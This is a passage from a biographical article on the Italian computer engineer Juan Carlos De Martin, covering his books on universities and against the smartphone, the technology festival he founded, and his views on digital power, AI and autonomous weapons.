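| Democracy | Elections continue, but citizens have less say | Educate citizens and host informed public debate |
| Environment | Economies use nature as a mine and a dump | Study the damage and help society to manage it |
| Technology | Biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing carry large risks that interact | Develop technology around citizens' priorities and study its effects early |
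| Economy | Growth is slow and middle-class incomes in rich countries stagnate | Examine the failures of economics as a discipline |
| Geopolitics | China's rise could lead to a war for dominance | Work across disciplines to understand the world and protect peace |
| Italy | Industry has shrunk, young people lack jobs and education has lost funds | Study the country's own problems, such as the gap between north and south |

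De Martin says this choice is partly arbitrary. He leaves out terrorism because he thinks it is almost always an effect of the other forces.

His account of democracy matters most for the rest of the book. In a "substantive" democracy, results generally match what the majority wants, and citizens take part between elections through referendums, petitions or citizens' juries. In a "weak" democracy, citizens only vote every few years for candidates whom others have chosen. He argues that Western countries moved towards substantive democracy after 1945 and have drifted towards weak democracy since about 1980. He blames this drift on neoliberal policy, which weakened the welfare state and trade unions and gave wealthy people more influence over government.

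De Martin is cautious about AI in the book. He reports warnings from Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that machines could escape human control. He contrasts these with the view of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thought human-level AI implausible because nobody knew how to begin building it. AI's progress since then has made Floridi's argument much harder to defend. De Martin also cites Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who wanted researchers to concentrate on the harms of software already in use. He himself calls a treaty against autonomous offensive weapons a necessary step.

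#### The case against a market in universities

De Martin accepts that graduates earn more, even in Italy, and that universities should prepare people for work. He objects to making this their only purpose. He imagines a nineteen-year-old who enrols purely as an investment and chooses her degree, and perhaps each exam, by its expected return. If study benefits only her, it seems reasonable to make her pay for it, borrowing if necessary, and paying makes her a customer. Supporters of this reasoning may not like its other implication, that if universities exist only to train workers, employers should pay for them and it is unclear why taxpayers should.

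He sees the competition for public money as a second market, an odd one because the state is the only buyer. The Italian state has often announced the criteria for judging universities after the period being judged had ended. Researchers respond by publishing more papers on narrower subjects, which leaves them less able to deal with problems as broad as the six challenges.

Some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusions. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities to patent inventions from federally funded research. Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, found in 2004 that only a few rich universities had profited, while the others on average did not cover their costs. De Martin suspects that the law's real aim was to make universities think like companies, but the poor returns could also mean that legislators were too optimistic. He also compares a German plan for 1,000 permanent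 professorships over fifteen years with the country's 27,000 doctorates a year, and calculates almost 400 doctorates for each stable post. This leaves out existing chairs that fall vacant and the many graduates who want to work elsewhere.

De Martin sets out three duties for universities in place of the market model. They should educate whole persons, who will also be citizens and capable workers. They should look after knowledge over generations, including fields that nobody currently finds useful, because a society cannot predict what it will need. They should also serve democracy, as institutions of almost constitutional rank, without entering party politics. This last limit may be hard to keep, since a reader who supports the reforms of Thatcher and Reagan could fairly regard De Martin's own history of democracy as a political position.

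The literary scholar Mario Barenghi reviewed the book favourably in *A cosa serve l'Università?* (2017). He thought its chief merit was to ask what a university is for, a question that many academics avoid. He stressed that employers cannot say which skills they will need in a few years, so narrow training produces less adaptable workers, an argument that should interest even readers who care only about growth. He disagreed with De Martin about evaluation, which he did not think universities should reject in principle, although he disliked how the Italian evaluation agency carried it out. This correction seems fair, since a publicly funded university has to account for that money somehow.

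### Vice rector and founder of a festival

De Martin soon had a chance to act on the third duty as Politecnico's vice rector for culture and communication, a post he held from March 2018 to June 2023 after almost three years in its Academic Senate. He already knew how a large public festival worked, having sat since 2011 on the steering committee of Biennale Democrazia, Turin's festival on democracy. He has also been on the scientific council of Treccani, which publishes Italy's national encyclopedia, since 2011, and is a member of the Turin Academy of Sciences.

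De Martin conceived the Festival della Tecnologia, a public festival on technology and society, for the university's 160th anniversary and curated it with the journalist Luca De Biase. It ran from 7 to 10 November 2019, with 160 events and more than 300 speakers. Attendance was about 50,000, or roughly 300 people per event, a large audience for talks about technology. The total counts people once for each event they attended and doesn't show how many came from outside the university.

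Because of the turnout, Politecnico made the festival permanent under the name Biennale Tecnologia. The next edition was in November 2020, during the pandemic, and in 2021 the organisers expanded their activities for secondary schools. That October, in *La grande migrazione online*, De Martin (2021) wrote about the drawbacks and opportunities of the move of many human activities online over thirty years, some completely and others only in part. He and De Biase also curated the 2022 and April 2024 editions, the latter ten months after his term as vice rector ended.

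## The smartphone book and his views on AI and digital power, 2023 to 2026

De Martin published *Contro lo smartphone. Per una tecnologia più democratica* ("Against the smartphone. For a more democratic technology") on 22 September 2023, three months after he left the vice rector's office. The book is free to read online. In 2016 he had asked who holds power in the internet as a whole, and in the book he asks the same about the device most people now use to reach it. He describes the phone's parts, predecessors and manufacture, then its effects on users and the companies that control it, and he ends with a manifesto. Giulio De Petra (2024), in *La macchina più utilizzata nella storia dell'umanità*, a talk for the political research centre CRS, picked out the opening scene, in which five adults and six teenagers sit in the shade of pine trees by the sea and stare silently at their phones for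 several minutes.

The interviewer for Il Venerdì di Repubblica's *Un altro telefonino è possibile (forse)* (2023) admitted that his article would have been much harder, or impossible, to produce without smartphones. He had talked to De Martin by phone, recorded the conversation with an app, and read some of the proofs on his own phone. In *la Repubblica* that month, De Martin also called the smartphone extraordinarily useful, but he named four problems with it: it is becoming necessary, it is becoming the only way to do many things, it is opaque and unfaithful to its users, and a handful of large companies control most of it.

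### How a useful device becomes compulsory

People first buy smartphones because they are useful. De Martin argues that once nearly everyone has one, banks, clinics and public offices begin to drop alternatives such as the counter, the telephone line or the paper form. Each service that does so makes life harder for people without a smartphone. Some of them give in and buy one, which leaves the remaining alternatives with fewer users and makes them look even more wasteful. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each step may be sensible for the organisation that takes it.

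Losing alternatives also makes society more fragile. If people can pay or show a medical booking only through an app, a fault at one company can shut out millions, and a flat battery shuts out the phone's owner.

De Martin therefore asks whether people should need any personal device to work, study and enjoy their rights. He wants the law to recognise a right to do without one in all dealings with the state and in all essential private activities. De Petra considered this passage more important than any of the book's proposals for a better phone, because public offices are making it harder to do without a device.

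The obvious objection is that a counter few people use costs money, and in a private business the other customers pay for it. De Martin's case is strongest for things that people cannot refuse or easily live without, such as taxes, health care and a bank account, and weaker for a concert ticket. His word "essential" allows for this difference, but a legislator would have to decide what counts as essential.

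### From the personal computer to the smartphone

De Martin contrasts the smartphone with the personal computer of the 1970s, which gave its owner almost complete control. He calls the smartphone its "neoliberal descendant", a very personal computer that quietly watches and manipulates the person who bought it.

People other than the owner make the decisions at every layer of a smartphone. The manufacturer decides which parts of the hardware an owner can replace. Apple or Google decides what the operating system permits and runs the store that supplies most of the apps. Developers decide what their apps do and what data they collect, and much of that data ends up on company servers. De Petra took a general method from this part of the book, asking what a manufacturer has chosen to prevent a device from doing, since the device's features show only the choices that suited the manufacturer.

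The comparison makes the personal computer look a little better than it was. Most owners ran Windows, whose code they could not inspect, and few ever opened the case. The main difference is that they could install another operating system without asking Microsoft, even if most didn't, while iPhone owners cannot replace Apple's.

### The app stores

When the book came out, Apple and Google charged a standard commission of 30% on sales of apps and digital goods through their stores, with lower rates for smaller developers. De Martin objects to the commission and to the companies' power over their stores. A store's owner can exclude a legal app, and a government that wants an app to disappear needs to pressure only one or two companies. In September 2021, for example, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, under pressure from the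 Russian government. Android users could still install it from elsewhere, but iPhone users had no ordinary way to do so.

The companies defend their control on security grounds. A phone holds its owner's messages, location and bank access, and most people cannot tell a safe program from a malicious one. A company that checks every app before anyone can install it can stop many attacks early and remove a bad app quickly.

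De Martin replies that people have installed whatever they liked on personal computers for forty years. This shows that an open system can be useful and successful, but not that it is equally safe, because those years also brought viruses and ransomware. Apple's own Macs are a better argument for his side. Their owners can install programs from outside Apple's store, and Apple still scans many of those programs for known malware, so a company can check software without being its only seller. The security argument also does little to explain a 30% commission.

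### The contact-tracing apps

His second case comes from the spring of 2020, when governments wanted apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In the usual design, each phone sends out random codes by Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. The dispute was over what should happen after a positive test.

In a centralised system, the infected person's phone sends the codes it has received to a server run by the health authority, which works out whom to warn. Epidemiologists can study how the disease spreads, but the state also gets a record of who has been near whom. In a decentralised system, the phone uploads only the information other phones need to recognise its codes. Those phones download it and check for matches themselves, so the authority never receives the list of contacts.

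France and Britain initially wanted a centralised system. Apple and Google built a shared tool for decentralised systems and offered it only to public health authorities that accepted their conditions. A government could still write its own app without it, but iPhones restricted Bluetooth use by background apps, so such an app worked badly unless people kept it open. Britain gave up its first design in June 2020, while France kept a centralised app.

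De Martin grants that the companies' design protected privacy, but he objects that two private companies set the terms of a public health measure for elected governments. The reviewer for the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica found this the most disturbing part of the book and wrote that the companies had told governments that the companies would make the rules. De Petra praised the book for accurately describing how the two companies had in effect obstructed apps that could have saved many lives. He gave no figures for this claim, and many countries, including Italy, ran apps on the companies' design.

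In the first case, De Martin worries that governments can use the companies to remove an app, and in the second that the companies can refuse a government. These worries are in tension, because a company strong enough to turn down a health ministry may also be able to turn down a secret police force. His position is still consistent if he objects to private companies making such decisions at all, since in both cases a few executives decided a political matter and no citizen could vote them out. A reader who trusts Apple more than their own government will probably find the second case much less troubling than he does.

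### The manifesto and European law

De Martin ends the book with twenty points meant to make the smartphone more respectful, fairer and more faithful. By a faithful phone, he means one that serves its owner and does not spy on them for others. Antonio Casilli (2024), in *Against the Smartphone*, described the manifesto's goal as technology fully under the user's control, while La Civiltà Cattolica's reviewer wrote of greater control by institutions. The two descriptions are compatible only if institutions control the companies and leave the phone to its owner. If governments controlled the phone itself, they would have the same kind of power as the app stores, which worries De Martin.

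The same reviewer noted that some of the points were already law and that others soon would be. EU law has since changed in two areas that matter for his argument:

| Area | What EU law requires | What remains in the companies' hands |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has obliged Apple and Google to allow rival stores and to let developers point customers to offers elsewhere | Apple still checks every iPhone app and introduced new fees for developers who use the new options |
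| Batteries and repair | Since June 2025, sellers of new phone models have had to meet standards for battery life, spare parts and software updates. The 2023 Batteries Regulation set February 2027 as the date for portable batteries that users can generally replace themselves | Manufacturers of sufficiently durable, water-resistant phones may leave battery replacement to professional repairers under the 2025 rules |

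In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers. The new law gives iPhone owners in the EU a choice they did not have in 2023, but Apple kept much of its influence over how attractive that choice is. De Petra had warned of something like this, arguing that regulation alone can create a dangerous illusion of governing companies stronger than the regulators. He said it works only if the wider public also understands what is at stake.

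The battery rules are relevant to the environmental part of the book. La Civiltà Cattolica's reviewer gives the average life of a smartphone as two years, and each replacement means more mining, factory work and carbon emissions. An easily replaced battery removes one reason to buy a new phone, but not others, such as fashion or apps that need a faster processor.

### How reviewers received the book

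Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, reviewed the book for the daily *il manifesto* in March 2024. He praised its range, from a personal prologue to central chapters thorough enough for a university course, and compared it with Jack Qiu's work on Apple's factories and Kate Crawford's on the land, labour and data behind AI. He also offered a gentler reading of the title, in which the phone and its user are "against" each other like two people leaning on each other. This reading is ingenious but fits the book awkwardly, since De Martin calls the phone unfaithful.

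Casilli is a research associate at the Nexa Center, which De Martin co-directs, and De Petra was presenting the book at his own organisation's event, so their praise is less useful for judging how sceptics would receive it. La Civiltà Cattolica's reviewer was more independent but also favourable, and accepted some of the book's weakest claims, including that bright screens bring on cataracts and macular disease, for which there is little clinical evidence. The reviewer also cites rising depression and suicidal behaviour among people who grew up with smartphones. This correlation is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that phones caused the rise.

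De Martin's main argument would hold even if smartphones were harmless to health. A tougher critic would more likely ask whether users mind having a closed phone. Many people have chosen one because somebody else looks after it, and De Martin has to persuade them that this convenience has greater drawbacks than they think.

He has continued to make this case since. In spring 2025 he gave five public lectures on the technology, economics and power of the smartphone. The Nexa Center lists five articles he wrote for *il manifesto* between August 2024 and December 2025, two of which have headlines about bans. "Smartphone, cambiare prima di vietare" ("Smartphones: change them before banning them") appeared in December 2024. "Cambiare i social media invece di vietarli ai minori" ("Change social media instead of banning minors from them") appeared a year later, a week after Australia's ban for under-16s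 took effect. This position follows from the book, since a ban on children's use leaves the product unchanged for everyone else.

### AI and the computerization of the world

In December 2024 De Martin extended his argument from phones to computing as a whole in the Nexa Center's *The computerization of the world and international cooperation*. He proposes "computerization of the world" as a clearer name for what he and others had called the digital revolution. He dates the start of the process to 15 February 1946, when the early electronic computer ENIAC was publicly inaugurated.

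For about thirty years, computers spread through laboratories, large companies and government offices. From about 1976, cheap integrated circuits brought them into homes, schools and small firms. In a third phase, from the mid-1990s, they spread to people, through the smartphone, and to everyday objects and spaces. De Martin thinks this changed what those objects are. Unlike an ordinary lamp, which anyone can see is controlled by the person at the switch, a connected lamp can act by itself for reasons its owner cannot see, and somebody far away may be able to control it.

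De Martin treats AI as the fourth phase of this history. He acknowledges its "outstanding results in several fields", but he is mainly concerned with how it affects the distribution of power. A few companies already owned the digital world's data centres and submarine cables, and AI strengthens their position because it needs huge investments. These companies have built mostly for private profit. He accepts that this brought many benefits to everyone, but it also left collective problems unaddressed when nobody expected to make money from solving them.

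He calls many countries, including important ones in Europe, "digital colonies" because they do not control the infrastructure for communicating, storing and processing information, which he says states have always considered essential to sovereignty. The dependence is real, but "colony" suggests conquest, and European governments mostly bought these services by choice. The word also covers very different degrees of exposure. A country that could replace its rented foreign data centres within a few years is much less exposed than one that could not.

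For the next twenty years he proposes three goals:

- Each state should be able to develop its own digital capacities and autonomy.
- The United Nations should set up procedures to deal with military uses of computing, above all AI, and the talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons should lead to a binding treaty.
- Countries should work together on problems such as climate change, migration and economic development, perhaps through UN-level institutions that pool data, skills and computing power.

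The first goal would be very expensive if each country pursued it alone. For a small country, the shared institutions in the third goal may be the only realistic way to get much computing power without depending on a large company or a powerful neighbour.

The treaty is the most specific proposal, and De Martin had already called for such a ban in *Università futura*. He compares it to the agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and writes that autonomous weapons are "in part already a troubling reality". They would be harder to inspect, because the difference between a drone that a person steers and one that picks its own targets may be entirely in the software. The Geneva talks also work by consensus, so one major military power can block an agreement. These obstacles are serious, but they don't weaken his reasons for wanting a treaty.

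De Martin ends the essay with a warning about "another global, self-destructive catastrophe". He compares it to the Second World War, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so he seems to have in mind a war between states. He does not discuss the possibility that AI systems could escape human control, a concern he had attributed to others in 2017. Placing AI in an eighty-year history helps him ask who owns it and for what purpose, questions that are easy to miss when focusing on the newest model. But it may also lead him to pay too little attention to what is new about AI, especially the possibility that its owners may not fully control it.

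### Teaching, research and the next books

De Martin and Antonio Vetrò, a senior researcher at Nexa, also teach a course called "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" to master's students in computer engineering at Politecnico. According to the Nexa Center, students learn the professional duties of people who write software that society depends on, and they study how politics, economics and culture influence the design of an AI system. They also have to propose alternative designs and explain the benefits, risks and values behind each. De Martin takes a similar approach in the smartphone book, where he treats a finished product as one choice among several. Students also have to assess the positive effects of AI, which he covers much less in his essay.

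De Martin and Vetrò have supervised related research by their doctoral student Marco Rondina, who was working on responsible AI with the company Clearbox AI (Nexa Center, 2022). For his earlier thesis, he examined how well the makers of AI datasets document them. Nexa's newer projects include two financed by TIM, one on liability for harm caused by generative AI and the other on the effects of widespread AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. A third project covers the history and philosophy behind China's computerization since the 1980s, with a focus on AI. China matters for De Martin's account of digital power because the companies at the centre of the smartphone book are American.

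According to the Berkman Klein Center, Pluto Press will publish an updated and expanded English edition of *Contro lo smartphone* in 2027, titled *The Compulsory Machine: Power, Exploitation, and the Fight for a Democratic Smartphone*. The Italian publisher Einaudi will publish a new book by De Martin on the computerization of the world in 2028.
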